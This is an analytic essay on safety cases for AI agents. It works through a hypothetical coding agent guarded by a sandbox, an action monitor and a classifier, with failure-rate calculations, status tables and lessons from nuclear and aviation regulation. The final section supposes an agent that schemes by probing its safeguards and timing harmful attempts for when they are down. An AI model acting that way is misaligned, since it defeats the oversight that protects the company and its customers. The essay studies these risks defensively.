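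If every safeguard must be tested before anyone relies on it, the same rule applies to the tests, and each test needs another test without end. Engineers stop testing their tests when they can compare a tool's results with answers they already know, as the developers of the thrust reverser did with their truncated log. They also stop when an error would have to get past several unrelated checks. At Darlington, the regulator left the compiler out of the mathematical inspection because it had a good record and the tests ran the code it produced.

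Verification works for much of the software around an AI model. For example, a person can check by hand that a scoring program counts a crashed test as a failure. Verification works less well when an evaluation tests abilities the evaluators lack, because they do not know the right answers. The presumption can still require them to measure what they can and claim only what those measurements support. For the most capable models, that evidence may not be enough to justify release, which raises the argument about a ban again.

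### Safety cases that become paperwork

Requiring evidence may also produce documents without improving safety. On 2 September 2006, a Royal Air Force Nimrod patrol aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan shortly after mid-air refuelling, and all 14 people on board died. The Nimrod had a safety case, most of which BAE Systems had written for the Ministry of Defence, with QinetiQ as independent adviser.

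Charles Haddon-Cave, a senior lawyer who led the official inquiry into the Nimrod aircraft accident, published the Nimrod Review in 2009. He found that the safety case had missed the key dangers, although a careful one would have been the best chance to prevent the accident. BAE Systems had left about 40% of the hazards "open" and another 30% "unclassified". The people involved were required to show that the Nimrod was safe, but they assumed it was because it had been in service for 30 years, so they treated the safety case as a formality.

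Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, argued in 2011 that asking engineers to show that a system is safe leads them to look for evidence that it is and overlook the rest. She would rather have them look for ways it could cause harm.

Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, one of the three outside investigators of the Hugging Face attack, has similar doubts about AI. In early 2025 he predicted that companies were unlikely to produce safety cases offering high assurance if very powerful AI arrived within a few years. Feakins and colleagues report that he also expects safety cases to have bad "epistemic effects", making people reason worse, and would prefer developers to focus on collecting evidence. They reply that engineers in established industries use safety cases to gather evidence about risks from the start of development.

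Feakins and colleagues criticize much of the work on AI safety cases for treating a model as safe because its developer could find nothing wrong with it before release. They point out that aircraft engines are safe because of decisions engineers made throughout the design, not because test planes failed to crash. If Feakins and colleagues are right, a developer could submit a safety case that looks thorough but relies mostly on having found no problems, which is the weak evidence that the presumption of unfitness was supposed to exclude.

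One possible remedy is to have a second team argue that the system is dangerous. Clymer and colleagues suggest that regulators read such a "risk case" alongside the developer's safety case. Feakins and colleagues object that risk cases were meant to replace safety cases rather than accompany them, and that the Ministry of Defence considered and rejected the idea. Their point about the history is fair, but it is weak evidence against using an opposing team. Such a team would directly address Leveson's concern if it had enough access and time.

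#### Whether safety cases reduce accidents

There is little direct evidence on whether safety cases reduce accidents. Industries usually adopt them after a disaster, when they are changing many other things too. The inquiry into the Piper Alpha explosion made 106 recommendations, for example, and the British government also moved offshore safety to a different regulator. Even a large fall in accidents afterwards would not show how much the safety cases contributed. In a 2017 report for NASA, David Rinehart, Knight and Jonathan Rowanhill reviewed more than 50 sources and interviewed nearly a dozen practitioners about assurance cases, the broader category that includes safety cases. They identified seven claimed benefits and evidence for and against each, but their review could not establish an effect on accident rates.

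Leveson also cites a more encouraging example of the wider practice of demanding evidence before use. The US Navy lost 16 submarines outside combat between 1915 and 1963. After the last of these, the Thresher, it set up the SUBSAFE programme, which requires objective evidence that the parts that keep water out and allow a submarine to surface are sound. The Navy has since lost one submarine, the Scorpion in 1968, which had not been certified under the programme. Submarines improved in other ways over the same period, so SUBSAFE may not deserve all the credit, but its record suggests that a strict default can work when inspectors check physical evidence rather than only reading an argument.

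### Withholding credit instead of use

The arguments so far concern systems that could cause harm, but keeping an unverified safeguard switched off, such as the company's monitor, may leave people less safe. In the earlier example, the company can expect 0.1 harmful events a year with the sandbox alone. If the monitor fails independently of the sandbox, using it cuts this to 0.05 when it misses half of the attempts, and to 0.09 even when it misses 90%.

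The company should therefore use the monitor, but assume it isn't there when deciding which passwords the agent may have or whether a person must approve its commands. The company's safety claim will then be true even if the monitor doesn't work, and the company will be safer than it claims if the monitor does work.

This holds only if the monitor does not change how people behave. Staff who see a monitor running may give the agent more work or approve its requests with less care. If the number of harmful attempts grows enough, the company ends up worse off than it would have been without the monitor:

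| Attempts the monitor misses | Harmful events a year, if attempts stay at ten | Growth in attempts that cancels the benefit |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.01 | Ten times as many |
| 50% | 0.05 | Twice as many |
| 90% | 0.09 | 11% more |

In general, a monitor that misses a share m of attempts does more harm than good if attempts increase by a factor of more than 1/m. The risk is greatest when the monitor is poor, and a company that has not tested its monitor cannot know whether it is poor.

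OpenAI's July evaluation shows how a weak safeguard can encourage more permissive use. OpenAI almost certainly wouldn't have run tens of thousands of agents on hacking tasks with its classifiers switched off if it hadn't had a sandbox. It trusted the sandbox too much, though running the same agents without it would have been even more dangerous.

Withholding credit prevents the formal version of this problem, because the company is not allowed to grant extra permissions based on an untested monitor. It does less to prevent informal reliance, such as an engineer approving commands without reading them because they assume the monitor will catch any problem. The company could measure this by occasionally inserting harmless but suspicious commands and checking whether engineers stop them. If engineers miss more of these commands after the monitor is installed, the company should hide the monitor's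 output from them or take it out of service until somebody has tested it.

Some companies might ask for partial credit for an untested monitor. British nuclear inspectors generally let an operator assume that an unproven computer system fails on about three demands in ten. At that rate, the company could expect 10 × 0.01 × 0.3 = 0.03 harmful events a year, or one in 33 years, which is still more often than its limit of one in 50 years. The nuclear figure is also for reactors, which don't try to fool their protection systems. An AI agent that was trying to avoid the monitor might succeed nearly every time, so an untested monitor should get no credit against that danger.

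A safeguard can also cause harm directly, as Boeing's MCAS software did on the 737 MAX. A monitor that only raises alarms doesn't have that kind of power, but one that can cancel commands might interrupt a database update halfway, and one that holds administrator passwords gives an attacker something to steal. Before using such a monitor, the company should verify that it cannot do serious damage. This is often easier than showing that it catches nine dangerous commands in ten, which the company needs to do only before relying on it to reduce risk.

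A similar rule should apply to evaluations. A developer can act on a bad result from an untested evaluation, but should not use a good result to justify removing another protection.

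## How would such a rule be applied to an AI agent?

Suppose the company now wants its coding agent to work on live systems, with passwords for the customer database and permission to release software. The figures in this example are invented, and nobody has tested the procedure. The company already has the sandbox and the action monitor. It adds a misuse classifier, which checks the model's inputs and outputs for signs of hacking. It also has two evaluations. One measures how often the agent attempts something seriously harmful, and the other measures how good it is at breaking into computers.

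The company wants to claim that the agent will cause no more than one serious breach in 50 years, or 0.02 a year.

### Which claim depends on which component

The company starts by splitting the main claim into smaller ones and writing down what each depends on.

| Claim | Component | What else has to work |
|---|---|---|
| The agent attempts serious harm about ten times a year | Behaviour evaluation | The program that scores it |
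| The classifier stops nine attempts in ten | Misuse classifier | The connection to the agent's model |
| The monitor stops nine attempts in ten | Action monitor | The feed of commands and the monitor's server |
| The sandbox contains nine attempts in ten | Sandbox | The network settings and the package server |
| The agent is no better at hacking than the people who tested the sandbox | Hacking evaluation | The evaluators' skill at bringing out the agent's abilities |
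| The three safeguards seldom fail together | None | Separate servers and different underlying models |

The figure of ten harmful attempts a year assumes that the agent will make one in every 2,000 tasks, as it did in testing, and that the company will give it 20,000 tasks a year, as it expects to. This is only a best estimate, because one attempt in testing is very little evidence. The sandbox's failure rate is set higher here than in the earlier example to keep the arithmetic simple. The last claim is the easiest to overlook because no component is designed to make it true.

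All six claims have to be true, so the company needs to be very sure of each. Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, calculated how sure for one small part of the cyber template by Goemans and colleagues. They expanded it into a claim that a developer would detect a new type of attack and take its model offline within seven days. That claim rested on seven parts, and for 95% confidence in the whole, each part needed a confidence of p, where:

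p⁷ = 0.95

p = 0.993

With six claims, the company needs about 99.1% confidence in each, and it can't honestly be that sure of a rate based on one observed attempt. Barrett and colleagues doubt that developers could reach such figures in practice, but suggest that several different lines of evidence for the same claim might help. They cite interviews with 19 safety practitioners, of whom 13 viewed putting numbers on confidence negatively and one positively. The company should probably use such figures only to find its weakest claim, which here is the first.

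### The effect of shared faults

If the three safeguards failed independently, all three would miss the same attempt once in a thousand (0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1). Now suppose that in 2% of attempts a single fault disables all of them. For instance, the monitor and the classifier might run on a server that also controls the sandbox's network, and somebody might leave that server misconfigured for a week each year. The chance that nothing stops an attempt is then:

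0.02 + 0.98 × 0.001 = 0.02098, or about 2.1%

| Design | Chance that every safeguard fails | Breaches a year, from ten attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Three safeguards, no shared fault | 0.1% | 0.01 |
| Three safeguards, 2% shared fault | 2.1% | 0.21 |
| Four safeguards, 2% shared fault | 2.0% | 0.20 |
| Three safeguards, 0.1% shared fault | 0.2% | 0.02 |

With the 2% fault, the company can expect a breach about every five years, ten times as often as its limit allows. Adding a fourth safeguard barely helps, because the fault would disable that one too. *SAGE* (2026), which proposes a framework for AI guardrails, proves more generally that a developer cannot certify a joint failure rate below the probability of the common cause, however many layers it adds. In an example from *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025), ten independent layers that each fail one time in ten all fail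 together once in ten billion times. A shared fault with a 2% probability would raise that rate to 2%.

Nuclear engineers require independent layers for this reason, but they can still miss a fault the layers share. At Fukushima, one tsunami disabled the external power lines, the emergency generators and several backup batteries (*Adapting cybersecurity frameworks to manage frontier AI risks*, 2024).

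AI safeguards can also share faults they learned in training. *SAGE* warns that layers built on the same training data or base model fail together. Some evidence for this comes from software written by AI models. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) describes an experiment by Nogueira and colleagues with twelve models and 224 programming problems. Programs from different models failed the same tests far more often than they would have if their failures were independent, and a majority vote among five programs achieved less than half of the expected gain in reliability. Monitoring an agent is a different task from writing a program, but a company whose agent, monitor and classifier all come from one vendor should still expect some shared failures.

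The company can deal with the server by moving the safeguards to separate machines and having the agent stop whenever one of them does not respond. A shared blind spot is harder to find, because each safeguard may do well in its own tests. The company has to test all three together with planted attempts. To show with 95% confidence that all three fail together on at most 0.2% of attempts, it needs about 1,500 planted attempts, and at least one safeguard must stop each of them. Suppose the company manages this and just meets its limit.

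### What each status permits

The company next gives each component one of four statuses.

| Status | Meaning | What the agent may do |
|---|---|---|
| Verified | The component passed its latest test, nothing relevant has changed, and everything it needs is working | Full access |
| Overdue | The component has a record of passing and nothing has changed, but its next test is late | Reduced access with compensating measures for seven days, then shutdown |
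| Unverified | Nobody has tested the component, or something relevant has changed since the test | Shutdown, except for tests on an isolated machine |
| Failed | A test, an incident or a review has shown that the component does not do its job | Shutdown, and staff review what the agent did since the last sound test |

The agent's access depends on the component with the worst status. Under reduced access, the agent loses the database passwords, and an engineer approves every command that would change a live system. A shutdown stops only the work that depends on that component. If the monitor fails, the company can still make a narrower claim that doesn't mention the monitor, such as one about an agent that reads one repository and holds no passwords.

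The seven days come from a calculation like the one for the diesel generators. Suppose that the overdue monitor has in fact stopped working. The classifier and the sandbox then both miss about 1.1% of attempts, including the shared fault:

10 × 0.011 × 7/365 = 0.002 breaches

That is about a tenth of the company's allowance for the year, even before counting the engineer's approvals. If the classifier were also out of action, the same week would use nearly the whole allowance. The company therefore shuts the agent down when two safeguards are overdue at once. It also limits how often it may use the seven days, since being late every month would by itself exceed the allowance.

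A "verified" status needs evidence with an expiry date.

| Component | Evidence that earns "verified" | When the evidence expires |
|---|---|---|
| Sandbox | A red team with access to the source code fails to get out | After six months, or when the network, the package server or the agent's hacking ability changes |
| Action monitor | It catches nine in ten planted commands, some of them disguised | After 30 days, or when the monitor or the agent's model changes |
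| Misuse classifier | It stops nine in ten attempts by people trying to get past it | After 90 days, or when somebody publishes a new way around it |
| Behaviour evaluation | It detects models that researchers have trained to misbehave | When the agent's model, instructions or tools change |
| Hacking evaluation | It gives a high score to a model with known hacking ability | When the agent's model changes, or evaluators find better ways to bring out its abilities |

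Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, recommend a similar mixture. Auditors would examine things that change slowly, such as a company's governance, once or twice a year, review releases and incidents as they happen, and monitor fast-changing behaviour automatically. One of their concerns is "configuration drift", in which the model stays the same but somebody gives it a new tool or relaxes a filter. An old test result can then be misleading.

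### Keeping the statuses up to date

An engineer who updates the table by hand will eventually miss an update. A "dynamic safety case" is meant to solve this by linking each claim to live data, so that a change in the system triggers a review of the claims it affects. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes a 2024 proposal of this kind by Cârlan and colleagues, in which software helps people revise the case. Its developers demonstrated it on a template for cyber risks, so it is still some way from routine use on a live product.

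The live data are safety performance indicators. UL 4600, a safety standard for autonomous products such as self-driving cars, already requires them. An indicator is a measurement with a threshold, and crossing the threshold means that the associated claim is false. *Towards an Argument Pattern for the Use of Safety Performance Indicators* (Ratiu, Rohlinger and colleagues, 2024) lists responses that range from driving more slowly to grounding the whole fleet. For the agent, one indicator could be the number of dangerous commands that the monitor missed and the sandbox stopped. A sudden rise would suggest, perhaps weeks before the monitor's next test, that the monitor had become worse.

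An indicator can also give no warning when its claim is false. If both the monitor and the sandbox miss a command, the count doesn't change. Ratiu and colleagues therefore propose second-order indicators, one of which goes off when a loss occurs without warning from any other indicator. If the agent deleted a database without such a warning, the company would know it had to improve its indicators as well as its monitor. Ratiu and colleagues present this as initial work, based on an analysis of the standard.

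Lee and colleagues also offer a pattern for arguing that a system is still safe after an update. The developer shows that it followed its procedure for changes, that the new version does not do significantly worse on safety tests, and that the indicators remain within preset limits. A system can meet the second condition even if it has become less safe. Suppose the monitor caught 90 of 100 planted commands before an update and 83 afterwards. The difference is not statistically significant at the usual 5% level, but the monitor may now be missing 70% more commands. The developer should instead decide in advance how large a drop in performance is acceptable, and run enough tests to rule out a larger one.

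Lee and colleagues tested a different approach, which requires a new system to be no worse than the old one. In a pilot, an AI model replaced one of two people who score bids for government contracts. On 200 synthetic bids, the reviewers' inconsistency was 2.8% with the AI and 3.0% without it. That difference amounts to less than one bid, so the AI could still be somewhat worse. The result also doesn't show how the AI would perform after an update.

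### Three events

#### A new model version

The vendor announces a new version of the model behind the agent. Both evaluations tested the old version, so they are unverified for the new one. The monitor and the classifier also become unverified because the new version may phrase its commands differently. The sandbox does too if the new version is better at hacking. One change can therefore leave all five components unverified, much like a common-cause failure.

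The agent doesn't have to stop working, since the company can keep the old version, whose evidence is still good, and test the new one on an isolated machine:

1. Testers run the hacking evaluation. If the new version scores no higher than the old one, the sandbox keeps its status. Otherwise the red team has to attack the sandbox again.
2. They run the behaviour evaluation, and recalculate the number of attempts a year.
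3. They test the monitor and the classifier on commands that the new version wrote.
4. They repeat the planted attempts against all three safeguards together.

This works only if the company knows which version it is running, so it should specify a fixed version in its contract. It could also check for unannounced changes by regularly asking the model the same questions and comparing the answers statistically.

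#### A missed monitor test

The monitor's monthly test was due on 1 June, and on 4 June someone notices that it was missed. The monitor has passed its last 11 tests and nothing has changed, so its status is overdue. The agent moves to reduced access, and the company has until 8 June to run the test. The seven days start on the due date, so the company gains no time by noticing late. At American reactors, the equivalent period starts when the missed test is discovered.

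If the monitor passes, the agent gets its passwords back. If it fails, the company shuts the agent down and looks for anything the monitor should have caught in the agent's commands since the last successful test. As with a diesel generator, a monitor that has failed does not regain its status just by passing a repeat test. If the monitor had never passed a test, its status would have been unverified and the seven days would not have applied.

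#### A flawed evaluation

An engineer discovers that the program scoring the behaviour evaluation counted crashed runs as good behaviour. Of the 2,000 test tasks, 400 had crashed. If the crashes were unrelated to the agent's behaviour, the rate is one attempt in 1,600 tasks, or 12.5 a year. If the agent attempted something harmful in every crashed run, the rate is 401 in 2,000, or about 4,000 a year, and the company could expect eight breaches.

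The evaluation's status changes to failed. In Barrett and colleagues' method, an unresolved doubt about one claim leaves every claim above it unsupported, including the top one. The company therefore currently has no supported safety claim, although its three safeguards work as well as they did the day before. It shuts the agent down and checks whether the same program also scored the monitor's tests.

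The engineer reads the 400 logs in two days and finds three more harmful attempts. Four attempts in 2,000 tasks means 40 a year:

40 × 0.002 = 0.08 breaches a year, or one in about 12 years

This is four times the limit. The agent can go back to reading repositories, but it can't access the live systems until the company reduces the number of attempts or improves the safeguards.

### Where the checking can stop

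The chain of checks on the monitor's test can end with the program that scores the test. An engineer writes 50 sample results, including a crashed run and a command that deletes the live database, and marks the correct score for each. If the program scores them all correctly, the company doesn't need another program to check the engineer's list, although a colleague should read it.

How far to follow each chain depends on how much harm an error would cause. If the monitor misses twice as many attempts as the company thinks, the expected breaches rise from 0.02 to 0.03 a year. If the agent makes twice as many attempts, they rise to 0.04. The behaviour evaluation therefore deserves more scrutiny than the monitor's test, but it currently has the least evidence behind it.

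Brundage and colleagues apply the same idea to whole companies with four "AI Assurance Levels". At the first, auditors spend a few weeks on one system and largely believe what the developer tells them. At the second, they spend months, see internal records and repeat some of the developer's tests. At the third, they monitor the company for years and can examine anything. At the fourth, they should detect even a determined attempt to deceive them. Brundage and colleagues estimate, with very high uncertainty, that an audit costs $300,000–600,000 at the first level and $1 million or more at the second. The company with the agent would probably not pay this for one tool. It could reasonably rely on an audit of the model that the vendor had commissioned, and spend its own money on the sandbox and the monitor.

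The checkers also have to be independent, because outsiders can notice problems that insiders no longer see. Barrett and colleagues cite a missile defence system in which an external review found a risk of accidental launch, partly because the reviewers had no strong expectation that the system was safe. Their experiment illustrates how hard independence is to achieve with AI. They asked 50 simulated experts to estimate how likely various doubts about the cyber template were to prove justified. All 50 were copies of a small language model, GPT-4o-mini, assigned different roles. The panel's estimates hardly varied when they repeated the exercise, but copies of a model can all make the same mistake.

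Money can also compromise an auditor. Brundage and colleagues want lead auditors to own no shares in the companies they audit, and their pay not to depend on what they find. They also want the industry to find alternatives to letting companies choose and pay their own auditors. They propose an "auditor of auditors", modelled on the body that has overseen the accountants of American listed companies since the Enron scandal. The new body could withdraw an auditor's accreditation, and the government would approve its standards. Final oversight would then rest with somebody who is publicly accountable, as it does in most industries, although this falls short of proof.

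When Brundage and colleagues wrote in January 2026, auditors had piloted only the first level. One of the earliest examples was METR's review of an Anthropic report on the risk of sabotage by Anthropic's models. Apollo's four months inside OpenAI seem closer to the second level. The status table requires certificates that lapse automatically after a change. These belong to the third level, which Brundage and colleagues thought might be feasible in early 2027 if heavy investment began soon. A company with one agent has a much easier task than an auditor of a whole AI laboratory, but it would be among the first to attempt the third level.

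### Where the nuclear and aviation model fits badly

AI models are updated more often than aircraft software, which manufacturers freeze after certification, so that the cost of verifying it is spread over years. If the vendor replaced its model every two weeks and the company needed ten days to test each version, the agent could work on live systems for only four days in every 14. Keeping the old version available while the new one is tested solves this, as long as the company accepts being slightly behind. But some updates fix security flaws, and delaying those is also risky. The company could run the updated agent with reduced access until testing is finished, although a strict reading of the table would forbid this.

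**Open-ended use.** A thrust reverser does one job, but staff will give the agent tasks that nobody thought of when the company tested it. Habli and colleagues observe that safety cases for frontier models mostly examine a model's abilities in isolation from any particular setting, and they want the cases to cover the whole system, including the people who work with it. The company can limit the agent to a list of task types and treat each new type as unverified, though this gives up some of the flexibility it paid for. *Adapting cybersecurity frameworks to manage frontier AI risks* suggests learning more from cybersecurity, where failures also happen in many different ways and defenders have to adapt quickly.

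**Open-weight release.** If the agent runs on a model whose weights anyone can download, the company benefits because no vendor can change or withdraw its copy, but the developer is in a much worse position. If the developer's evaluation turns out to be flawed after release, nobody can shut down the copies the way an authority can ground an aircraft type, and users can remove the safeguards. A status of "overdue" or "failed" would therefore have no practical effect. Before release, the developer would need an inability argument that still holds after other people have trained the model further, with a large margin for abilities that the evaluators missed.

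**Models that act against their safeguards.** Unlike a faulty pump, an agent could time its failures for when the backup is down. The calculation for the agent assumed that its attempts come at random times, so few would coincide with the shared fault. A fault rate of 0.1% could mean that all the safeguards are down for about nine hours a year. If the agent could detect those hours and saved its ten attempts for them, the company could expect ten breaches a year instead of 0.02, even with every component still marked "verified". The simulated panel put the chance that models would scheme and get around further training at 19%, its lowest figure for any of the eight doubts, but a panel of language models is not a reliable source for that estimate. For an agent that might behave this way, the company should replace the average failure rates with the worst rates a red team can produce. It should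 also count any attempt by the agent to probe its safeguards as a failed behaviour evaluation.
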